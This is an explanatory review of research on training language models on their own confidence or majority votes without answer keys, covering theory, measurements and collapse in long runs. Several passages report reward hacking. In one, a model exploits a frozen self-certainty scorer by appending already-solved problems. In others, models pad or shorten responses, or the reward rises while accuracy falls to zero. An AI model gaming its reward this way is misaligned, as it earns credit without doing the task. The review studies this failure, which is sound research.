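Training to the best policy multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). With β at 1, an answer that starts at 60 per cent rises to 80, 92 and 97 per cent over three rounds, if each round starts from the previous round's policy and reaches the best one. Real updates move only part of the way to the best policy each time.

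The theorem is that p approaches 1 geometrically, meaning the remaining probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. If every round reached the best policy, that factor would approach e^(−1/β), or about 0.37 when β is 1. Eventually the model gives only the answer that won the first vote. The responses that lead to this answer keep their initial probabilities relative to one another, so training does not favour good reasoning over a lucky guess that reaches the same answer.

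The proof assumes that the winning answer stays the same in every round and that each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the best policy. The first assumption is reasonable for a large group of responses with a clear favourite, but in a group of eight, the winner could change between rounds if the top answers are nearly tied. The theorem describes what happens after the winner is settled and leaves open which answer wins.

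He and colleagues tested these assumptions by training on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses to each. The most common answer to each problem never changed, and its share of the responses rose from between 7 and 15 per cent to at least 98.5 per cent after 50 steps. In a harsher test, they took votes on 1,024 questions once and used the results for 1,024 updates. The model's answers came to match those votes completely, and its accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero.

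Most of their longer runs left out the penalty. Without it, the best policy for a fixed vote would put all its probability on the winning answer at once, so the theorem still gives the direction of change but not the rate of convergence.

The full theorem covers only majority vote. For rewards that always rise with a response's own probability, He and colleagues sketch a proof in which the likelier response always gets a higher reward, so its lead grows. They say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis because likely and unlikely responses can both pass through positions where the model's probabilities are far from uniform. Responses A and B are an example of this problem. Zhang and colleagues' proof covers self-certainty, but only for the tabular learner.

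### Two baselines for the same score

How long a reward for confidence keeps changing a model depends partly on the baseline the trainer subtracts and on whether it rescales the result. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and usually divides by the group's spread, so self-certainty scores of 60.0, 60.1 and 60.2 earn the same advantages as 40, 50 and 60. A confidence prediction error is the score minus a remembered baseline, with no division. If a learner expects the middle score each time, its errors are a hundred times smaller for the first group than for the second.

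If the trainer leaves out the division, GRPO's advantages shrink just as much. The push may still fade less than that, because many trainers use an adaptive optimiser, which enlarges updates that have been small for a while. Wilson and colleagues point out that such an optimiser largely cancels a roughly constant shrinkage of the updates.

The two baselines would differ even without the division. Suppose every response to a question used to score 50 and every response now scores 80. The remembered baseline gives each response an error of +30, while GRPO gives each an advantage of zero because they all have the same score. GRPO also avoids the problem that mixing easy and hard trials causes in the stripes model. It compares a response only with others to the same question, so the best attempt at a hard question still gets a positive advantage.

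This comparison is an inference from the two formulas. Testing it would require training the same model on the same confidence scores with each baseline.

Dividing by the spread also affects majority-vote rewards. If seven of eight responses agree, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38, and the one that disagrees gets −2.65. When the one that disagrees is the only correct response, GRPO pushes against it harder than it pushes in favour of any other response.

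### When wrong votes cancel

The sharpening theorem and the two-answer case assume a separate model for each question. In practice one model answers every question with the same parameters, its adjustable numbers, and the trainer adds up the changes from a batch of questions before applying them. Wilson and colleagues argue that a wrong vote does lasting harm only if it pushes the parameters in the same direction as other wrong votes.

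They treat the change from each question as a vector, which lists how much to move every parameter. Adding the vectors for a batch gives the update. Let G_true be the update that a verifier would produce and G_vote the update from majority votes on the same responses. The two differ only because of questions where the vote chose a wrong answer. The vote update splits into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − s)·G_true + M

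The shrinkage s is the fraction of the verifier's update that is missing from the update the votes produce. The misdirection M is the part of the votes' update at right angles to the verifier's. If a verifier would move the model 10 steps north and votes move it 8 steps north and 2 steps east, the shrinkage is 0.2 and the misdirection is 0.2 times the length of the verifier's update. Shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, and only misdirection changes the direction of the update.

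How large the misdirection becomes depends on how vectors add up. For B vectors with a typical length of m and an average cosine of ρ between pairs,

(length of the sum)² = B·m²·[1 + (B − 1)ρ]

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Wilson and colleagues use ρ to measure coherence, the degree to which the vectors share a direction. The sum of 256 vectors of length 1 has a length of 16 if ρ is 0, and 41 if ρ is 0.022. So a shared direction too weak to notice in any pair of questions can dominate the sum over a batch of several hundred.

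The same arithmetic applies to wrong votes. Suppose 30 per cent of the votes in a batch are wrong, the errors are individually as large as the true changes, and the true changes have a coherence of 0.022. Misdirection, as a fraction of the length of the true update, would then be:

| Questions in the batch | Errors with no shared direction | Errors as coherent as the true changes |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
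| 256 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 |

A large enough batch removes the misdirection, no matter how many votes are wrong, unless the errors share a direction. In that case, some misdirection remains however large the batch is.

Random mistakes in the marks are the simplest case. If each mark has a 30 per cent chance of being flipped, a right response receives 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3. The gap between them is 0.4 instead of 1. The average update is therefore smaller but points in the same direction, as it does for any error rate below 50 per cent.

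### Measurements on five models

Wilson and colleagues used five models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to test whether real votes behave like this. They sampled 16 responses to each mathematics question and calculated how raising each response's reward would change the model. This let them work out the update under any reward from the same responses.

The obvious test is the cosine between a vote update and a verifier update. But even two verifier updates from different questions fall well short of 1, because most of what each question contributes is specific to it. The researchers therefore split the questions into halves and compared the vote update from one half with the verifier update from the other. For a benchmark, they compared verifier updates from the two halves. They also corrected for the noise that comes from having a limited number of questions:

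corrected cosine = X / √(YZ)

X is the cosine between a vote update and a verifier update, Y is the cosine between two verifier updates, and Z is the cosine between two vote updates. Sampling error can push the result slightly above 1.

| Model | Questions | Two verifier updates | Vote and verifier | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 164 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
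| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 636 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 151 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 247 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 208 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

On all five models, the vote updates pointed in the same direction as the verifier updates, within measurement error, even though the votes were often wrong. At the start, Qwen3-4B-Base's most common answer was right on only about a third of the training questions.

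The wrong votes mattered little because, in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own vector accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output to that question. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer but some correct responses. The researchers estimated that the vote update would still have raised the chance of a correct response on 82 per cent of them, because the other questions in the batch outweighed the wrong label.

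Measurements of coherence also support the argument. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between pairs of true changes was 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 on questions where it was wrong. The average cosine between pairs of errors was 0.0004 and 0.0002 respectively, about what a purely random reward would produce.

The main table leaves out questions on which a verifier would mark every response the same, since these contribute nothing to the verifier's update. They include the questions that the model never answered correctly, where votes could do the most harm. Wilson and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-4B-Base comparison with all 256 questions. The corrected cosine was 0.985, but the misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the length of the true update. The errors still seemed to lack a shared direction, but a training step on a batch of this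 size would be considerably noisier.

Some of the agreement may also have little to do with mathematics. Votes and verifiers both give 0 to a response without a readable answer, so training with either teaches a model to finish and put its answer in the expected place. Qwen3-4B-Base improved partly in this way. In its verifier run, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67 to 84 per cent over the first eight steps. The researchers did not measure how much of the shared direction came from format.

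### The same error rate with a different pattern

If coherence matters more than the number of errors, two sets of equally inaccurate marks should be able to have very different effects. Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by corrupting a verifier's marks in two ways. They either flipped marks at random or flipped the same share according to a rule about length, marking the longest right responses wrong and the shortest wrong responses right. They then tested several other rewards on the same responses:

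| Reward | Marks that differ from the verifier's | Corrected cosine with the verifier update |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, marks flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Verifier, marks flipped at random | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Verifier, marks flipped by length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Verifier, marks flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Verifier, marks flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
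| Vote for the answer with the most self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | not a 0-or-1 mark | 0.97 |
| Self-certainty | not a 0-or-1 mark | 0.90 |

Flipping 31 per cent of the marks at random barely affected the direction of the update. Flipping the same share according to length turned the update slightly away from the correct direction. Flipping a tenth of the marks by a shared rule did more damage than flipping three tenths at random.

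Self-certainty falls between these cases. It favours the same kind of response on every question, so its errors tend to share a direction, and a larger batch cannot remove them. A cosine of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and 0.97 to about 14. Without adjustment for length, the cosine ranged from 0.95 for Qwen3-4B-Base to 0.54 (about 58 degrees) for Qwen2.5-7B. Adjusting for length raised Qwen2.5-7B to 0.96, so most of its error came from a preference about length. The same adjustment lowered the two Llama models from 0.86 and 0.88 to 0.79 and 0.76. The Llama models had been instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests) and the Qwen models had not, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of tuning from that of model family.

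This makes majority vote a safer internal reward than self-certainty, at least at the start of training. A confident writing style can raise the self-certainty reward on every question, while a wrong majority usually reflects a mistake specific to one question. An off-the-shelf reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, had a related but smaller weakness, with a corrected cosine of 0.98 and an interval that stayed below 1.

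Majority vote can also reward an error that many of a model's answers share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. Its answers to each problem would agree, so they would all win the vote and receive a perfect reward. With no differences in reward, GRPO would make no further update, and the model would keep answering "0".

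### Where training on true answers pulls ahead

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point on the same questions, once with votes and once with a verifier. The two runs had almost the same accuracy on training questions until at least step 15. At step 20, the angle between the vote update and the verifier update on the same responses was only 14 degrees.

On 500 mathematics problems outside the training data, however, the verifier run ended ahead. Single responses were right 24 percentage points more often after 20 steps of training on votes and 26 points more often with the verifier. The gap was wider for the most common of 64 answers to each problem, which was right 74.7 per cent of the time before training, 77.2 per cent after training on votes, and 84.5 per cent after training with the verifier. So votes mostly taught the model to be more consistent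 in giving the answer it would already have reached by sampling many times, as the sharpening theorem would suggest.

But sharpening doesn't explain all the results. On 66 of the hardest problems, the base model's most common answer was wrong. After 20 steps of training with votes, it was right on 13 of them, or 20 per cent. Sampling variation alone would change about 7 per cent. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

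The gap between the runs is harder to explain. By the researchers' calculations, a batch of 256 questions was already more than enough for most errors to cancel, and doubling it to 512 did not clearly close the gap. Small errors may build up from step to step. Over nine steps, the average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true updates. The total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors had shared no direction (p = 0.005). The researchers do not claim that this accounts for the whole gap.

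A further test shows that a fixed standard is not always better than a moving one. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current model's votes with votes from the untrained model, which were right almost as often (33 against 35 per cent). The old votes produced only 63 per cent of the true update, compared with 98 per cent for the current votes. A finch benefits from a fixed memory of song because the memory came from an adult that could already sing, but an old copy of a model contains no more knowledge than the model had when training began.

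The evidence on training is still limited. Both runs used a single model and lasted 26 steps, and Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Entropy in the vote run rose sharply after step 15, and the researchers did not analyse the steps after that. They also measured the raw updates, before the optimiser rescales them.

### What each account explains

The single-question account explains why training on votes increases a model's consistency more than its accuracy. In the vote run, the gap between the average vote reward and actual accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while in the verifier run it stayed at 0.09 to 0.10. The model trained on votes agreed with itself more often without a matching gain in accuracy, as we would expect from the covered scratch card experiment.

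The account based on whole batches explains how a model can learn from votes that are mostly wrong, and how its answers can improve on questions it has never trained on. It also explains why, in an earlier majority-vote experiment that Wilson and colleagues cite, a model's average accuracy after training was higher than the accuracy of its majority answers before training. Sharpening alone could not have raised the average above that level, because it only makes each original majority answer more likely.

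The two accounts apply under different conditions, so they disagree less than they seem to. When a model trains repeatedly on one question, there are no errors on other questions to cancel its wrong answer, so the sharpening theorem should predict the outcome well. Training on a large batch of new and varied questions is much closer to the setting in which Wilson and colleagues found that errors cancel. They expect votes to fail when a model has misconceptions that affect many questions, or when it trains on the same questions until their errors accumulate.

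Neither account fully explains why He and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall in long runs. One explanation consistent with both is that errors are specific to each question at first, then become coherent as the model settles into habits that win votes across questions, such as favouring one kind of answer. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by measuring the coherence of the errors throughout a run that ends in collapse. If it is right, coherence should start to rise before accuracy falls.

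## Short training runs: what models gain without an answer key

If most errors cancel early in training, a model should be able to improve for a while on internal reward alone. Several research groups reported in 2025 that models did. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025; presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026) gives the fullest account, describing a method called Intuitor. Intuitor differs from GRPO only in that it rewards each response for its self-certainty, without checking the answer.

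### One pass through 7,500 problems

The main experiment used two base models (models without instruction tuning) from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The training data were 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Each update used 128 problems with seven sampled responses to each, and after 58 updates the model had seen nearly every problem once. Zhao and colleagues also trained the same models with the same settings on true answers, and the larger one on majority votes. These are the larger model's scores, in per cent:

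| Test | Before training | Self-certainty | Majority vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 41.6 | 29.9 | 34.1 |

MATH500 has 500 problems, none of them in the training data. Training on self-certainty led to 34 more correct answers, and training with the answer key led to 46 more. The 12-problem gap is small enough to be chance.

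The model trained on self-certainty improved faster at mathematics but stopped improving sooner. After 10 updates it scored 61.8 per cent on MATH500, against 59.6 per cent for the model trained on true answers. It gained nothing more on this test in the remaining 48 updates, while the other model climbed to 63.6 per cent. One likely reason for the fast start is that self-certainty differs between responses to almost every question, whereas an answer checker gives no signal when all seven responses are right or all are wrong. Self-certainty may therefore be useful as a warm-up. One pass through the data with self-certainty, followed by one with true answers, took the model to 67.2 per cent, against 64.4 per cent for two passes with true answers.

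The gain in programming is more surprising because the model practised only on mathematics. Part of the gain came from the model starting to attempt the problems. Zhao and colleagues show the model's answers to one programming problem at several points in training. Up to update 20, it only copied a placeholder comment from the prompt. At update 30 it reasoned through the problem but wrote a program that failed, and at update 40 it wrote a correct one. In other samples, the model trained on true answers still returned only the placeholder or refused to answer.

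The programming result also depended on the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Without it, the LiveCodeBench score was 8.1 per cent, lower than before training, although the MATH500 score hardly changed. In larger models, the advantage of self-certainty over training with true answers mostly disappeared. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters reached 75.0 per cent on MATH500 with either reward, and its LiveCodeBench score was 19.0 per cent with self-certainty and 20.0 with true answers.

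### A frozen scorer and a moving one

In Intuitor, the model that earns the reward also computes it, so the scorer changes at every update. Zhao and colleagues compared this with a frozen scorer, a copy of the untrained model that graded every response. Around update 100, the model being trained learned to exploit the frozen scorer by answering the question and then appending another problem that was already solved. Responses suddenly became much longer, and accuracy collapsed.

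A model can raise its self-certainty score without changing its answer by adding a long stretch of easily predicted text, such as a finished solution, because the score is an average over tokens.

Training stayed stable when the scorer changed along with the model, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that a changing scorer prevents this kind of exploitation. Their own work with larger models gives a reason to doubt this. With the original recipe, which uses a changing scorer, the 7-billion-parameter model solved the given problem and then started on an unrelated one. It did this before any training, and training made the behaviour worse. The researchers stabilised the run with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more responses per question. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the prompt had included an instruction to stop right after the boxed answer. A changing scorer may help, but these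 runs also relied on other protections.

A fixed standard again did worse than a moving one, as it did when Wilson and colleagues replaced current votes with votes from the untrained model. The frozen scorer measured only which text was easy to predict, and keeping it fixed made it easier for the model to exploit.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether self-certainty still distinguished right answers from wrong ones after training. They compared the self-certainty scores of right and wrong responses on MATH500 with a statistical test of how consistently one group ranks above the other. Right responses scored higher after both kinds of training, and the separation was greatest in the model trained on self-certainty. A learner can learn from its own confidence only if that confidence tends to be higher when the learner is right, as it was for the people judging stripes.

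However, the test measures ranking, not calibration. A model that was 99 per cent sure of its right answers and 95 per cent sure of its wrong ones would pass easily. Average self-certainty also rose under both kinds of training.

### Rewarding low entropy and agreement

RENT (reinforcement learning via entropy minimisation) uses the token entropy reward. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on five tests rose from 50.2 to 57.7 per cent. They found that entropy in the last few tokens of a response, around the final answer, was most closely related to accuracy, while entropy early in the response had little relation to it.

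RENT trained models on the same questions it tested them on, without the answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K. This is called test-time adaptation, and it is a legitimate way to use a model, but it does not show that the improvement carries over to new questions. On GSM8K, which had separate training questions, five of the six models gained 1.1 points or less.

EM-RL, which Shivam Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2025, also rewards low entropy. Zhao and colleagues tested a low-entropy reward on their smallest model, which already tended to repeat itself. After a few updates, the model produced the same character whatever the prompt. Their 3-billion-parameter model at first did as well with the low-entropy reward as with the self-certainty reward, then declined. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports meaningful gains in as few as 10 steps and warns that reducing entropy further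 may harm reasoning.

Majority-vote reward became widely known through TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues published in 2025. TTRL trains on the test questions. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, majority-vote reward did as well on MATH500 as reward based on true answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and RENT averaged 57.7 per cent against 55.9 per cent for majority vote. RENT's whole lead came from the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems, and the two averages on the other four tests were almost identical.

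### The share that is format

Zhang and colleagues repeated much of the Intuitor experiment, with the same 3-billion-parameter model, the same 7,500 problems and eight responses to each. They then sorted the model's answers to MATH500 by whether each was right and whether it was in the required format. A standard score counts only answers that meet both conditions.

| Updates | Right, in the required format | Right, in the wrong format | All right answers |
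|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives 235 right answers at update 40, but its categories add up to 261 right and 235 wrong, so the two totals seem to have changed places.)

By update 20 the standard score had risen by 28 problems, while the number of right answers had fallen by two. The model had learned to put answers where the grader looks for them, which is a useful skill but isn't better reasoning.

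Zhao and colleagues did not do this count, so format may account for much of their gain too. It almost certainly does for their smallest model, which produced repetitive nonsense at the start and rose from 9.0 to 53.0 per cent on MATH500. The two groups also report different results later in training. Zhang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model had fallen to 49.6 per cent at update 60, below where it began, whereas Zhao and colleagues report 61.2 per cent after 58 updates. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' prompt, Zhang and colleagues' prompt did not tell the model to stop after the boxed answer, but neither group tested whether this caused the difference.

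Some gains came from finishing before the token limit. Zhang and colleagues describe a polynomial division with a remainder of −13x + 3. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the right remainder and confirmed it, but then discussed how to write it until it ran out of tokens. After 40 updates with the token entropy reward, it gave the answer and stopped. After 80 updates, it added 5x, 7x, −12x, −8x and −5x, got −5x instead of −13x, and stopped without checking.

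The training had reduced how often the model used words such as "but", "wait" and "check". At first this kept answers the model would otherwise have lost, but later it removed checks the model needed. Scores for the larger Qwen3-4B fit this explanation. On MATH500, with responses limited to 3,072 tokens, the token entropy reward raised accuracy from 59.1 to 79.8 per cent by update 60. On the 2025 AIME, with a limit of 20,480 tokens, accuracy fell from 50.0 to 38.5 per cent. The AIME is a harder and much smaller test, so the token limit may not be the only reason the results differ.

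If internal reward mainly teaches a model to follow instructions, it should do little for one that already can. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the model in the table, began at 63.6 per cent on MATH500, the score the base model reached in Zhao and colleagues' experiment after training on true answers. Its score fell to 62.1 per cent after 20 updates of self-certainty training and to 49.6 per cent after 80. Zhang and colleagues also blended the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Blends with up to 15 per cent of the tuned model improved with self-certainty training, while a blend with 20 per cent and the tuned model itself improved little or not at all.

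Zhang and colleagues attribute this to entropy, which was higher in the models that improved. But blending changes a model's ability to follow instructions as well as its entropy, so the test cannot show which one matters. The pattern is also not universal. An instruction-tuned Llama model in Zhao and colleagues' tests rose from 43.6 to 47.6 per cent on MATH500.

RENT provides the best evidence that models gain more than the right format. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained each model a second time with a reward only for following the required format. RENT beat this control in 25 of 30 comparisons. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the format reward accounted for about a third of the average gain. But in most of the comparisons, the models trained on the test questions. On GSM8K, the one test with separate training questions, the format reward did better than RENT for three of the six models.

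### Rewards that ignore the answer

A larger problem for these experiments is that some models improve even when the reward contains no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with randomly assigned rewards. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding the same model's confidence for 10 or 20 steps raised its score on the same test by 21.2 points. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later paper by some of the *Spurious Rewards* researchers, found a prompt that raised the score by 19.4 points without any training.

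| Change to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reported gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| Training on true answers | 29.1 |
| Training on majority votes | 26.5 |
| Training on incorrect answers | 24.6 |
| Training on random marks | 21.4 |
| Training on the model's confidence | 21.2 |
| A different prompt, no training | 19.4 |
| Training on format alone | 16.4 |

The figures for majority votes, incorrect answers and format come from the first version of the random-reward study, in which the gain from true answers was 28.8 points. The experiments did not all use the same settings, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, a gain of about 21 points on this model is no evidence that a confidence reward taught it any mathematics.

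Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward result to GRPO's cap on each update. Random rewards should raise a response's probability as often as they lower it, so without a cap the changes would cancel on average. The researchers argue that the cap makes the updates favour what the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in Python-like code that it never runs, and the share of such responses rose from 65 to over 90 per cent. According to the summary of *Spurious Rewards* for general readers, this style is associated with better mathematics scores in these models, so using it more raises the score without adding any new skill. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from the same training.

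Some of the reported gain may come from understating how well the models did before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found this problem in most of the seven popular reinforcement learning papers they examined, three of which were about confidence rewards. The causes included awkward prompts and poor extraction of answers. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original model would have done if tested properly. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the random-reward study, gives 64.3 per cent as a better estimate of that study's starting score, which was reported as 49.4. On that estimate, random rewards would have added about 6.5 points.

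Random marks help show what confidence adds. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training on random marks gave an average score of 52.8 per cent, against 55.5 for self-certainty, 55.9 for votes and 57.7 for RENT. On all five tests, the random-mark score was within half a point of the score from rewarding format alone, so this model seems to have learned only format from random marks. In Zhao and colleagues' setup, random marks severely damaged the 3-billion-parameter model, while self-certainty improved it.

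### What the model already knew

Qwen2.5-Math may also have been trained on the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B 3.8 per cent. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because the training and validation problems in MATH are so similar.

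*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a cleaner test on newly generated calculation problems that no model could have seen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when the reward was correct. With random rewards, it did not improve or made small, unstable gains, and with inverted rewards it quickly got worse.

Contamination doesn't explain everything, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random marks on synthetic arithmetic word problems. The study trained two saved copies of OLMo 2, an open model, on identical responses with identical random marks, 16 times each. One copy came from the end of the original training stage that used mostly web text, and the other from shortly after the developers switched to a more selective mixture of data. When the responses came from the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and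 the earlier one 0.6. Since the marks and responses were the same, the difference must come from what each copy could already do.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. The best of 32 runs with random marks raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 per cent. The model could not have learned any mathematics from these inputs, so training must have made it better at using what it had already learned.

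The best runs overstate what a trainer could achieve without an answer key. In the experiment with identical responses, the later copy's best run rose from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent, while the average gain was 4.5 points. Picking the best run requires knowing which answers are right, so the average is a better guide to what random marks can do on their own.

*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of these gains as an open question, because the studies differ in their prompts, models and settings. For internal reward, the most useful comparison may be with OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data. Random marks did little for the OLMo 2 models that Shao and colleagues trained. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment on a version with some instruction tuning, self-certainty raised the MATH500 score from 30.2 to 37.2 per cent, compared with 37.4 per cent for true answers. This gain is hard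 to explain by memorised test questions or by the benefit that Qwen models get from any reward. It could still come from changes in answer format, because nobody has sorted OLMo 2's new right answers as Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen's.

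## Long training runs: when confidence rises and accuracy falls

Zhao and colleagues' main experiment ended after 58 updates, with the model well above its starting score. In a much longer experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems. Each update used eight responses to each of 64 problems, so one pass through the collection took about 270 updates.

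### The rise and the fall

A model trained with majority-vote reward at first matched or beat the accuracy of a copy trained on true answers on three sets of competition problems. Its accuracy then fell while the vote reward kept rising, and the votes agreed less and less often with the marks an answer key would have given.

To check whether bad settings caused the fall in accuracy, He and colleagues varied four of them, and two mattered a great deal. Splitting each batch into one-problem updates made the model collapse within 20 steps, probably because the rewards came from a version of the model that earlier updates had already changed. The model also collapsed within 180 steps with 32 sampled responses per question and within 220 with 16, but lasted the whole pass with eight or fewer. A vote among more responses identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, so training sharpens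 towards it faster. The most stable combination of settings postponed the collapse to about step 1,000, roughly four passes through the data.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At its best, majority-vote reward roughly doubled the model's average accuracy on three competition tests outside the training data. On the DAPO problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, then dropped just as the vote reward jumped and the model's probabilities moved sharply away from those of the starting model. A copy trained on true answers kept improving slowly. Accuracy also dropped on the MATH problems after more than two passes through them.

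The rise in accuracy in this experiment is weak evidence of learning, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improves a great deal when trained on random marks. The fall is harder to attribute to the starting model or the problems, because the copy trained on true answers shared both.

### What the models write after the fall

He et al. compared five internal rewards and found three kinds of failure. With self-certainty and majority vote, accuracy declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass. With sequence probability, responses became shorter and shorter. With token entropy and average log-probability, which both average over tokens, the model padded its responses with repeated text.

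The last two failures follow from the formulas, since multiplying probabilities favours short responses and averaging favours predictable text, especially repeats of sentences the model has just written.

Majority vote scores only the final answer, so nothing in the reward keeps the rest of the response sensible. After the collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' run, the model wrote nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question. The entropy of that text was very high, whereas in He and colleagues' run, entropy fell faster when training used votes than when it used true answers. A trainer who watched only entropy could therefore miss a collapse.

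The fixed answer is also an extreme case of what Wilson and colleagues call coherent errors, because the model gives the same wrong answer to almost every question.

### Self-certainty up, accuracy at zero

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, studied what happens to Intuitor's reward over a longer run. They trained three models on the 7,500 MATH problems, with 64 problems per update and eight responses to each. One pass took 115 updates. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B at two points in the run:

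| Update | Accuracy on validation problems | Average self-certainty | Average token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 73.43% | 55.03 | 0.0957 |
| 80 | 0.00% | 61.54 | 0.0280 |

The model's reward was higher at step 80 than at step 30. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also ended at zero, and its self-certainty rose from 33.29 to 35.98 between steps 20 and 40.

A score of exactly zero is odd because the validation set had 4,965 problems, and a model that answered "2" to all of them would get some right. Unfinished responses are one possible explanation. Training cut responses off at 3,072 tokens, and a response can earn a high self-certainty reward without reaching an answer. If responses grew past the limit, accuracy would fall to zero even if some of the working was sound. Counting the unfinished responses would test this.

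Accuracy fell less in another comparison by Lu and colleagues, where a model trained with Intuitor's reward reached 69.7 per cent and ended at 62.7 per cent. They ran each of the variants below only once, so the exact figures could change in a repeat.

Lu and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to averaging self-certainty across tokens. They ranked the tokens in each response by self-certainty and trained separate copies of a model, rewarding each copy for its average self-certainty over one band of the ranking. Rewarding only the most certain tenth of the tokens produced quick gains and then a large loss. Rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain, and accuracy ended at about 60 per cent. This makes sense if the most certain tokens are mostly stock phrases and the model's real choices are among the least certain.

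Two further variants rule out simpler explanations. In one, the two responses with the highest self-certainty in each group got a reward of 1 and the other six got 0. Accuracy reached 75.89 per cent at step 20 but ended at 6.14 per cent, so the exact size of the scores was not the problem. In the other, the researchers threw away a random 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the responses before each update. Final accuracy was 0, 3.12 and 15.14 per cent respectively, so training on less data slowed the fall but did not prevent it.

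### How a reward can lead through the right answer

Lu and colleagues also built a toy model in which a reward for self-certainty is enough to produce both the rise and the fall. It has one question and three possible answers. At first, the model gives wrong answer B 80 per cent of the time, the correct answer C 19 per cent of the time, and wrong answer W 1 per cent of the time. The text that follows each answer adds a fixed amount, d, to the response's self-certainty: 0 for B, 1 for C and 2 for W. Training steadily raises a single parameter, θ, and the probability of each answer is proportional to

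(starting probability) × e^(dθ)

The probabilities then change like this:

| θ | Wrong answer B | Correct answer C | Wrong answer W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 3 | 9% | 44% | 47% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 4% | 95% |

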